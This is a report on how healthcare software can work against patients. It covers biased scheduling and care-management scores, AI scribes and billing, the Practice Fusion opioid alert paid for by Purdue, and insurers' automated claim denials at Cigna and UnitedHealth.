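Double-booking reliable patients gains the clinic very little and nearly always makes someone wait. If p is each patient's chance of attending, a second booking reduces the chance of an empty slot by p(1 − p) and creates a clash with probability p². Leaving aside overtime and delays to later patients, the second booking improves the schedule if the clinic counts an idle half-hour as more than p/(1 − p) times as bad as a patient's half-hour wait. That threshold is 1.5 for patients with a 0.6 chance of attending and 9 for those with a 0.9 chance. A clinic that values its clinician's time at five times a patient's will therefore double-book the first group but not the second.

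When a slot is double-booked, the patients who turn up may have to wait. A woman with a predicted chance of 0.6 who arrives on time has a 60% chance of finding another patient in her slot. If the clinic picks between them at random, she has a 30% chance of waiting half an hour because of the software's prediction about her. A patient with a slot to himself waits only if earlier appointments overrun.

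Shanklin and colleagues give an example with five patients and four slots. The software books the two patients least likely to attend into the same slot and the third least likely into the next one, so she waits if both of them come. Of the two patients most likely to attend, one never waits and the other waits only if all three less reliable patients come. That would happen about 22% of the time if each had a 60% chance of coming.

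### Longer waits for Black patients

In the United States, people on low incomes miss more appointments, and Black patients are more likely to have low incomes. A booking system that predicts attendance accurately will therefore give Black patients the worst slots more often, even if nobody intends it.

Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, measured this using data from a large specialty clinic whose Black patients had a higher risk of missing appointments. They found that standard scheduling software made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. They then tested several changes to the software, and Shanklin and colleagues compare the results:

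| Change to the software | Remaining gap in waiting time | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Give every patient the same predicted chance of attending | None | 14% |
| Remove postcode, employment and similar facts from the prediction | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise waiting for the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise waiting for the racial group expected to wait longest | Not statistically significant | 1% |

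Removing postcode and employment did not close the racial gap because a patient's history of missed appointments still correlates with race. The most successful change kept the same predictions but changed the software's objective from minimising everyone's waiting time to minimising that of whichever racial group would otherwise wait longest.

This solution is problematic because it uses race explicitly. A white patient with an unreliable car and a poor attendance record could stay in the double-booked slot while a Black patient with the same record moves out of it. The version that protects individuals regardless of race treats the two patients alike, but in the study it cost the clinic more and left some racial disparity. Shanklin and colleagues argue that ignoring race only preserves the existing disparity, though they do not recommend one method for every use.

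The 30% figure comes from one clinic's data, although INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, applied it to doctors' offices and other healthcare facilities generally. Samorani and colleagues tested their objectives on simulated and real data, which is weaker evidence than a trial in which clinics adopt a new objective and patients respond to it. In such a trial, patients who wait less might start attending more often, which would make the new objective look even better.

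Clinics now use such predictions routinely. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, a 2025 study, tested a model that runs inside the booking system of 12 community clinics in Texas, and checked its accuracy separately by race and ethnicity. That check is worth doing, but it cannot detect the problem that Samorani and colleagues found. Even if a model predicted attendance perfectly for every group, an optimiser that minimised schedule cost would still give the worst slots to the group that attends least.

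### A score that predicted cost

American health systems run care management programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital. It compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

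The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th, it sent the patient's doctor background information and asked whether the programme would help. More than half of patients scored below the 55th percentile, and the hospital did not ask any doctor to consider them.

The score was meant to find the patients with the greatest need, but it actually predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and it did this well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the automatic threshold, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

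Cost was a poor stand-in for need because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including difficulty with transport, jobs or childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. The developer had deliberately left race out of the data, but this did not prevent the bias, which came from having the software predict cost.

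To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection in which they replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known result, but it relies on knowing how ill people turned out to be, which no software could know in advance. A more realistic test was to train new models on the hospital's data, changing only what they predicted:

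| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost almost doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care. The selected group also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending. Which model is better depends on whether the aim is to find patients who are sick or patients with high costs.

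Doctors did little to correct the score. They made many of the enrollment decisions themselves, but the software determined which patients they considered. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, while choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

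### After 2019

The score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is no longer current, and its developer responded well to their findings. The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it then tried predicting a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone. This reduced by 84% the excess illness among Black patients compared with White patients who had the same score. The researchers hoped to put a better version into use later. Predicting cost had been normal across the industry, and it is less clear how many other developers changed their products.

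In 2024 the US federal health department issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by health providers that receive federal money. The rule applies the ban to tools that support decisions about patients' care. It gave providers until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate.

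This might not have caught the 2019 score, because a hospital that searched only for tools that use race as an input would have missed it. The general ban would still have applied. The department also explained that the provision does not cover patient-scheduling software. The rule could even make hospitals wary of the objective that worked best for Samorani and colleagues, because it uses race explicitly, while the standard objective that produces the longer waits does not.

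### Software that raises the bill

Providers also buy software that increases their income. The best evidence concerns AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. A clinician signs the note, so a scribe does not make autonomous clinical decisions, but the research gives some idea of what happens when a developer sells to the provider and the patient or insurer pays for the care.

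According to Advisory Board (2026), a healthcare research company, ambient scribes can raise revenue by producing fuller notes, suggesting extra billing codes and giving doctors time for more visits. Developers know this, and the *Policy brief* on ambient scribes and the "coding arms race", from December 2025, points out that Ambience Healthcare advertised that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". Earlier, scribes were sold mainly as a way to save doctors' time.

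The largest careful study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received a scribe, and compared the change in each group over the same period. Clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on notes per eight hours of scheduled patient time. They also had 0.49 more visits a week than expected from the change among clinicians without one (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.81). In the raw figures, visits fell in both groups, but less among clinicians with scribes.

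Rotenstein and colleagues used Medicare's prices to estimate the extra income from visits at $167 a month per clinician (95% confidence interval $87 to $248). That is about $79 for each additional visit, roughly the price of a routine follow-up, so the extra visits alone could explain the gain without any shift to more expensive billing codes. The revenue analysis was exploratory, and at four of the five sites clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so those who used one may have differed in other ways. The researchers did not assess whether patients needed the extra visits.

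A smaller study suggests that bills per visit rise too. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, examined 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, one of the five sites in the larger study. Doctors with scribes billed 0.04 more relative value units (the units American payers use to price medical work) per visit. Together with extra visits, this came to about $3,044 a year per doctor. Insurers did not reject more of their claims. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the increase reflected more care, more accurate coding or upcoding (billing for a more serious case than the patient's condition justifies).

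Other estimates are much higher but harder to assess. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, reports that the Peterson Health Technology Institute found one health system earning an extra $1,004 a month per provider, six times the average in the five-site study. Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI enabled scribing* examined six health systems that had announced they were using scribes. Visits at all six moved towards higher-paying codes between 2018 and 2024, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, but the American rules for choosing those codes changed in 2021. Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* reports that Trilliant's research chief accepts that the shift may reflect more accurate notes rather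 than deliberate overbilling.

Insurers make the strongest accusations. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents American insurers, estimated that more intensive hospital coding cost its companies $942 million between 2023 and 2025, according to Digital Trends' *There’s another reason to scoff at AI*. About $653 million came from some 55,000 additional cases that hospitals classified as complex. The hospitals where coding rose fastest classified more bowel operations as complex, but their patients did not stay longer or need more intensive care, transfusions or repeat operations. The American Hospital Association replied that patients are older and sicker and that AI can make records more accurate. Companies that make the AI tools blame the billing system, according to LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*.

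Both the insurers and the hospitals have money at stake, and the insurers' analysis does not separate the effect of AI from other changes at those hospitals. The hospitals' defence also has some support from a randomised trial of AI scribes. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the accuracy of diagnosis codes used for billing improved in that trial.

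For patients, it matters most that a new code describes something real. A hospital is not being disloyal if it writes a fuller note and earns a higher fee for work it actually did. In the maternity cases that TechTarget describes, which are harder to defend, hospitals recorded anaemia but many of the patients never had a transfusion or other appropriate treatment. Some of these women may have had mild anaemia that needed only monitoring. Otherwise, the hospital either failed to treat a condition it had found or billed for one that hardly mattered. A patient may then pay a larger share of the bill and have a misleading diagnosis in her record.

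### When efficiency serves patients

Providers have a serious defence of efficient scheduling, because missed appointments lengthen waiting lists and reduce the care a clinic can provide, as Parente, Salvatore and colleagues (2018) point out in *Using overbooking to manage no-shows in an Italian healthcare center*. If a clinic has 100 half-hour slots and each patient has a 0.6 chance of attending, double-booking every slot would leave about 16 empty instead of 40. Clinicians could use the other 24 to see people who might otherwise have waited weeks, so a clinic that refused to overbook out of concern for its patients could easily leave them worse off.

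*Health care overbooking cost minimization model*, a 2023 paper, lists better access and higher revenue as benefits of overbooking but warns that the wrong level produces longer queues. The defence of overbooking also works only if patients receive the time that the clinic saves, and it does not justify every way of sharing out the waiting. In the study by Samorani and colleagues, the clinic could have removed the racial gap with a 1% loss in schedule quality. A clinic that knows this and keeps the old objective can hardly argue that efficiency requires the gap.

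When a clinic predicts that a patient will miss an appointment, it can telephone the patient the day before, or offer a lift or an evening appointment, instead of double-booking the slot. The clinic pays for these measures, whereas double-booking uses the patient's time, and an objective that gives heavy weight to the clinic's time will favour double-booking.

Selecting patients for a limited programme can be defended in a similar way. Somebody has to choose, and doctors who each argued for their own patients might not choose fairly. There were also reasons to predict cost, since the programmes were partly meant to save money and very expensive patients might have the most to gain. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management saves money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, while it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Predicting avoidable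 cost would therefore have made more sense even for a hospital that cared only about its budget, and it would have led to more Black patients being selected.

Before 2019, a hospital that used the score could reasonably have thought it was finding the patients in greatest need. It failed in its duty of care because it had not checked whether cost reflected patients' actual health. A hospital that has read the study and still selects patients by total cost, because its contracts reward it for controlling spending, is putting its own interests first, even though the software and the list of selected patients would be the same in both hospitals.

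## The Practice Fusion opioid alert

Clinics and hospitals chose the objectives of the booking programs and the care management score, but in the Practice Fusion case an outside company paid to influence the software. Practice Fusion gave doctors its electronic health record for free and earned money partly from drug companies. In 2016 it agreed to take nearly $1 million from Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, for an alert meant to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids. These drugs act over many hours and carry a greater risk of overdose and death than immediate-release opioids. The alert only gave advice, and a clinician still wrote every prescription, so the case is a good test of whether a clinician's presence protects patients from software designed to serve another party's interests.

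### How Practice Fusion sold the alert

Most of what is known about the alert comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true when it settled that January. The document calls the drug company "Pharma Co. X". The department's *Information* against Purdue, which contains the charges to which Purdue later pleaded guilty, identifies the company as Purdue.

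Practice Fusion proposed the deal. Talks began in autumn 2013. The companies first discussed a tool to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioids, for example by asking about past substance abuse, but did not pursue it. By March 2015 Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion offered an alert based on the "brand objectives" of Purdue's three extended-release opioids. The targets included patients who had never taken opioids and patients taking immediate-release opioids.

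A Practice Fusion sales director calculated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. Practice Fusion knew that selling alerts on this basis was illegal. The director told colleagues, "Don't include the ROI in the proposal," and staff explained the return on investment to Purdue in person instead. Purdue itself forecast that 22,500 patients would switch to extended-release opioids and that it would earn back twice what it spent.

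The contract took effect in March 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $959,700, which came from the marketing budgets of the three drugs. On paper, both companies promised to follow national guidelines and not to encourage the use of Purdue's products.

### What the marketing staff changed

Purdue's director of eMarketing, who was not a doctor and had no expertise in treating pain, worked on the design with Practice Fusion. The director asked for a box where doctors could record that they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid, expecting this to make them reassess the treatment later. Purdue's head of marketing wanted to see a mock-up before approving the project, so Practice Fusion added extended-release opioids to the treatment options. Marketing staff also helped choose the pain questionnaire, define chronic pain and set the rules that triggered the alert.

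Doctors at both companies approved the result. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer had no experience of treating pain. But a Purdue doctor warned in April 2016 that the questionnaire could increase opioid use and that Purdue "can't look as if we are directing information or therapy". After the doctor raised concerns again in June, Purdue left the alert unchanged but revised its plan for analysing the results so that it would no longer measure the rise in its own sales.

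### What the doctor saw

The alert went live on 6 July 2016 with three prompts. The first was for the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second was a suggestion to use a questionnaire about the pain at its worst, at its least, on average and now, and it appeared if a patient had chronic pain or had scored four or more twice in three months. The third was for a follow-up plan, and it appeared if the patient had scored four or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

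The doctor could fill in the plan from an alphabetical menu that included physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, referral to a specialist, surgery and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". Purdue's staff had added the opioid option themselves. They had taken most of the list from a journal article about opioid abuse, which carried a warning that it was not a guide to treating chronic pain.

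Suppose a patient reported a pain score of five for a sprained ankle in August and six for a toothache in October. The software would have prompted for a pain plan and listed extended-release opioids as an option, although neither problem called for them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had published a guideline on prescribing opioids less than four months before the launch, and staff at both companies had read it.

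| Guidance available in 2016 | What the alert did |
|---|---|
| Start with immediate-release opioids (CDC) | Put both kinds in one menu item, even for patients who had never taken opioids |
| Reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain (CDC) | Offered them after two scores of four or more, even for unrelated short-lived pains |
| Prefer treatments other than opioids for chronic pain (CDC) | Listed opioids on equal terms with everything else |
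| Screen for substance-use disorder (the journal article) | Included no such screening |
| Record a plan whenever an assessment finds pain (a federal quality measure) | Asked for a plan only above a threshold or in chronic pain |

### Whether prescribing changed

By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients to 97,000 healthcare providers. It fired about 230 million times before Practice Fusion removed it in spring 2019, so Purdue paid less than half a cent per alert.

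Practice Fusion admitted that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. This difference suggests that the alerts increased prescribing, but they fired for patients in pain, and doctors who saw more of these patients would probably have prescribed more opioids anyway. Purdue's internal papers mention a control group, but the published documents do not explain how the companies chose it or give the prescribing rates.

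The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), which sets out the charges against Practice Fusion, goes further and alleges that the alerts caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. Practice Fusion did not admit this. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) would have required it to do so only if it broke the agreement and failed to remedy the breach.

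The companies presented a more flattering result on a poster at a public symposium. The share of care plans that mentioned opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. But the alerts also led doctors to record thousands more plans each month. If the total rose by more than 64%, the number of plans mentioning opioid therapy increased despite the smaller share. The poster did not include actual prescriptions or Purdue's marketing aims.

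At a private meeting in December 2016, Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescribing was shifting towards extended-release opioids. It also reported that only 39% of patients on these drugs had less pain afterwards, the worst result of any treatment it compared. Patients on the strongest drugs may have been the hardest to treat, but a company trying to improve pain care would have wanted to find out whether that explained the result. A Purdue lawyer who attended considered pausing the program, but it continued for more than two years.

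The alert probably increased prescribing, since both companies expected it to and the available figures suggest that it did. Nobody has published evidence good enough to estimate the size of the increase or the number of patients harmed.

### The penalties

Practice Fusion told investigators several times that it had found nothing troubling. It began to cooperate properly only in spring 2019, when prosecutors said they were ready to charge it. It then agreed to pay $145 million:

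| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $25,398,300 |
| Forfeiture of Purdue's payment | $959,700 |
| Civil settlement with the federal government and states | $118,642,000 |

The civil settlement also covered claims that Practice Fusion took kickbacks for 13 other sponsored alerts and dishonestly obtained federal certification for its software, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ELECTRONIC HEALTH RECORDS VENDOR TO PAY LARGEST CRIMINAL FINE IN VERMONT HISTORY*. The company did not admit these claims.

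Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with two felonies but agreed to drop the charges after three years if it kept to the terms. The company had to publish the underlying documents, report any kickbacks it discovered at rival companies and pay for an outside organisation to approve every new sponsored alert. In 2022 prosecutors accused Practice Fusion of denying that organisation adequate access to information and witnesses, and of failing to replace it after it resigned. Practice Fusion denied breaking the agreement but paid $200,000 and accepted an eleven-week extension, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022).

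Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to three felonies, one of them for paying Practice Fusion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Purdue's chairman admitted in court that one purpose of the alert was to sell more of the company's opioids. A judge did not sentence the company until April 2026. AP's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026) reports that the government will collect $225 million of the $8.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, under a deal that left more money for a wider opioid settlement. Prosecutors charged no individual employees or owners. Purdue dissolved on 1 May, and its successor is barred from marketing opioids, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today* (2026).

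These penalties were for much more than the alert, including Purdue's payments to doctors and its deception of drug regulators. They did little for patients who had received an opioid because of the software. Practice Fusion's money went to governments. Some victims will receive $8,000 to $16,000 from the wider settlement, but only if they can prove their claims, often with very old records.

### Loyal doctors, bought advice

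Most of the doctors who saw the alert probably did nothing disloyal. They earned nothing from Purdue for choosing an opioid, and they could close the menu or pick physical therapy. They benefited from free software that drug companies helped to fund, but that gave them no reason to prefer one treatment to another. Little in their conduct would have violated the AMA's rule against putting income above a patient's welfare.

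Yet patients did not get the loyal advice that the duty of fidelity is meant to ensure. A company that profited from one of the treatment options had influenced what their doctors noticed and which options they saw, and the doctors probably didn't know. Practice Fusion had promised Purdue "unbranded" messages, and RACmonitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company* describes the alerts as designed to look like unbiased medical information. The settlement papers don't mention any notice telling doctors who had paid for the alerts.

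A doctor's presence gave patients limited protection because every step looked like good practice, since doctors should ask about pain and write a plan. A doctor could reject the opioid option, but would have had trouble noticing that addiction screening was missing or that a marketing team had helped decide when the prompt appeared.

The effect was also spread too thinly for any one doctor to notice, even when looking back over three years of prescribing. If the alert caused 50,000 extra prescriptions, which is consistent with the prosecutors' claim, that would be one for every 4,600 alerts and about one for every two of the 97,000 providers.

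### If the rule had acted by itself

An automatic version of the alert could have changed prescriptions without a doctor's decision, switching patients from immediate-release to extended-release opioids whenever they scored four or more twice in four months. Doctors ignored the opioid suggestion in the great majority of cases, but they could not have ignored an automatic switch. If the rule had applied to only 1% of the patients who triggered the alerts in the first five months, it would have switched 75,000 people, more than three times Purdue's forecast.

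But investigators could have measured the damage much more easily. With a complete record of the rule, the patients' data and each prescription, they could have rerun the rule without Purdue's changes and listed every patient whose treatment would have been different. Somebody could then have warned or compensated those patients. When a doctor makes the final choice, nobody can tell which prescriptions the alert caused, which is partly why the number of extra prescriptions remains an allegation.

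Such a record helps only if someone outside the company can inspect it, and it would not reveal the motive, which prosecutors learned about from emails and spreadsheets. A sponsor's influence would also be harder to isolate in less transparent software, such as a language model with a commercial preference in its instructions.

### Was this ordinary fraud?

One could object that the case is about bribery and has nothing to do with automation. Purdue also paid doctors directly, through sham speaking fees, and prosecutors used the same anti-kickback law against both schemes. The alert was a simple set of rules that did what people designed it to do.

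The software did not cause the corruption. Nothing in the case suggests that an alert without a sponsor would have favoured opioids, so the case is poor evidence against automation in general. But the software let Purdue use a bribe to reach many providers while they were deciding on treatment. Purdue's sales representatives visited one high-prescribing doctor in Nevada at least 422 times in eleven years, whereas the alert reached 97,000 providers in five months.

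When a drug company pays a doctor, the doctor betrays the patient, and a licensing board can act against the doctor, who has a clear duty to that patient. Here, Practice Fusion took the money but did not have a doctor's relationship with the patients, and the doctors who did were unaware of the payment. Keeping a clinician in charge of the decision therefore does not guarantee fidelity.

### Which safeguards would have exposed it

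If the alert had said that Purdue's marketing department paid for it, doctors would have had a reason to distrust it. Publishing the criteria would have let outsiders see that two unrelated pains could trigger an offer of opioids. The most effective safeguard would probably have been for an independent doctor to compare the alert with the CDC guideline, because the conflicts were plain to anyone who read both. Doctors at the companies had read both, so the reviewer's independence would have mattered as much as expertise.

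Current US rules require only part of this. The Anti-Kickback Statute bans payment for recommending products that a federal health programme may pay for, but it doesn't require companies to publish their sponsorship deals. Drug companies must report many payments to doctors and teaching hospitals to Open Payments, a federal database, but they generally don't have to report payments to software companies.

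The federal certification standards for health records contain the closest thing to a disclosure rule. Even the 2014 edition, under which Practice Fusion certified its software, required products to let users look up who had developed a decision-support alert, who had funded its technical development and what research it relied on. It is unclear what Practice Fusion entered for the Purdue alert. The standards did not require the alert itself to name the funder, so a busy doctor might never have looked it up. The version in force from January 2025 kept the funding item and required more information about predictive software. In December 2025 the health department proposed cutting back these transparency requirements, and whether the funding item stays depends on the final rule. Certification is voluntary, although federal payment programmes give doctors strong reasons to use certified products.

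Medical device law gives some indirect support for publishing criteria. Software that advises clinicians can be exempt from FDA regulation if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This condition gives clinicians some access to the reasoning, but doesn't require the developer to publish it or name a sponsor.

No general federal rule appears to require that an ordinary alert be independently checked against guidelines before it goes live. Practice Fusion's settlement required outside approval, but only for the company's sponsored alerts, and the agreement was due to end in April 2023 even with the extension.

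## Insurance denials signed by doctors in seconds

The doctors who saw Practice Fusion's alert worked for their patients and could ignore it. American insurers, however, employ doctors called medical directors to review claims, and the insurer keeps the money when a claim is denied. Many states require such a doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. Press reports about Cigna and a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, both large insurers, suggest that software can make the decision first and leave the doctor to do little more than sign.

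### How a refusal to pay affects treatment

Health insurance generally covers care that the insurer judges "medically necessary". A patient who is refused coverage after treatment may have to pay for it, while one who is refused in advance, through a process called prior authorization, may never get the care. A refusal can also come partway through a stay in a nursing facility, and the patient then has to leave or pay, as a federal judge explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Medicare, the federal insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled, paid an average of $16,000 for such a stay in 2023, according to figures cited by KFF, a health research organisation. Few patients can easily pay that much, so a refusal often ends the treatment. A refusal made by software alone is therefore an autonomous clinical decision, even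 if the insurer calls it a coverage decision.

The medical director is not the patient's doctor and has never examined him. Part of her job is to protect a fund that all the insurer's members pay into. She can refuse a useless treatment, or one the policy excludes, without wronging anyone. But when she calls a treatment "not medically necessary", she is giving a medical opinion about one person, who has to live with the result. She therefore owes him at least a competent review of the relevant facts and an opinion that would be the same if approval cost her employer nothing. The AMA has a similar rule against putting an institution's gain above a patient's welfare, although it is about doctors who provide care.

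### Cigna's PxDx system

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum described Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") in 2023, using internal records and interviews with former staff. An algorithm compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. If the procedure matched the diagnosis, Cigna could pay automatically. Other claims went in batches to a medical director, who rejected each batch with an electronic signature without opening any patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

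Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 of them, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. At four minutes per claim, the doctors would have needed 20,000 hours to review them all, equivalent to nearly 60 people working full time for the two months.

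The system made small claims worth refusing. A traditional denial, with a nurse and a doctor reading the file, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. Its staff estimated this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Cigna then added the test. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the system's development, said it had saved billions of dollars and stopped payment for care that patients did not need.

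Many of the denials may have been correct, since a test that doesn't fit the diagnosis is sometimes a waste. But checking a claim against a list leaves out the doctor's reasons for ordering the test. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, another of its doctors upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

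Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. According to OPB, a public broadcaster, the company also told reporters that the system freed medical directors for more complex cases, and that a denial should not cost patients extra if they used a provider in Cigna's network.

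The timing matters because a denial cannot take away a blood test the patient has already had. PxDx decided who paid and affected care only indirectly, for instance if someone with an unexpected bill skipped the next test. But Cigna's own presentation on the nerve test had acknowledged that the change could raise patients' out-of-pocket costs. Automatic approval of some claims also does not explain why doctors signed the denials unread. The reporters could not establish how many claims the system approved, or how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

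### nH Predict and the length of a stay

The software in the UnitedHealth case, nH Predict, estimates how much care older patients will need after a serious illness or injury. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, built it on a database of about six million patients. It compares a new patient with similar people in the database and forecasts how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a September 2026 article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

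A hospital could legitimately use such a forecast to arrange help at home before a patient leaves. But an average for similar patients will be too short for some of them. A woman with a broken hip may need 30 days, even if similar patients usually stay 17, because her wound is infected or she lives alone up two flights of stairs. The forecast does no harm as long as someone checks how she is doing on day 17.

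The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth treated nH Predict's forecast as a limit, using it in place of doctors and requiring employees to follow it or risk losing their jobs, whatever the treating physician recommended. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, or about four hours on a 17-day forecast. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

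UnitedHealth denied in court that it had used nH Predict. The company calls the allegations unfounded and says that medical directors, not AI, make its decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). No court has yet decided who is right.

### What survives of the lawsuit

The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers sell as an alternative to traditional Medicare. Members must normally complete four levels of appeal before suing over a denial, and none of the plaintiffs had. Judge John Tunheim let them sue anyway in February 2025. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got close to the final level so that nobody finished the process. At that stage the judge had to assume these allegations were true, and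 if they were, further appeals would have been futile.

He then dismissed five of the seven claims because federal standards for how Medicare Advantage insurers decide on coverage displace state laws on the same subject. The plaintiffs therefore could not use state law to argue that the denials, or the use of nH Predict, were unreasonable. The two remaining claims are for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that its clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court can consider whether they did.

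This is a narrow basis for such a large case. An insurer that had used the same software but never mentioned physicians in its documents might have faced no claim. This basis also shapes the compensation the plaintiffs seek. One measure, described in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), is how much members overpaid in premiums for human review that they allegedly did not get. By this measure, a member whose stay was never cut short could have overpaid just as much as Lokken.

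In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose records on whether it had designed the technology to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than four years after the first complaint.

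### Why appeals do not give the error rate

Social media posts have claimed that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that over 90% of denials were reversed on appeal, but they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Better data come from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general. It covers requests for admission to nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. Neither set of figures reveals much about the patients who did not appeal:

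| | Inspector general's figures | Plaintiffs' figures |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Appealed | 1,800 | 20 |
| Reversed | 1,710 | 18 |
| Never appealed | 8,200 | 9,980 |
| Share of denials that were wrong, if every unappealed one was right | 17% | 0.2% |
| Share of denials that were wrong, if every unappealed one was wrong | 99% | Nearly 100% |

The plaintiffs' numbers are therefore compatible with almost any error rate. Even the lower figures assume that every reversal corrected a mistake, but an insurer may have reversed some denials because a missing document arrived. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate too high as an estimate of the error rate across all denials, though some patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal.

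A better method is to have experts review a sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. The inspector general did this for an earlier report and found that 13% of prior authorization denials were wrong, according to the American physical therapists' association (APTA, 2022). Between 2014 and 2016, Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 75% of the denials that were appealed, according to the hospitals' association (AHA, 2018). The comparison is rough because the years and types of care differ, but it shows how misleading a reversal rate could be.

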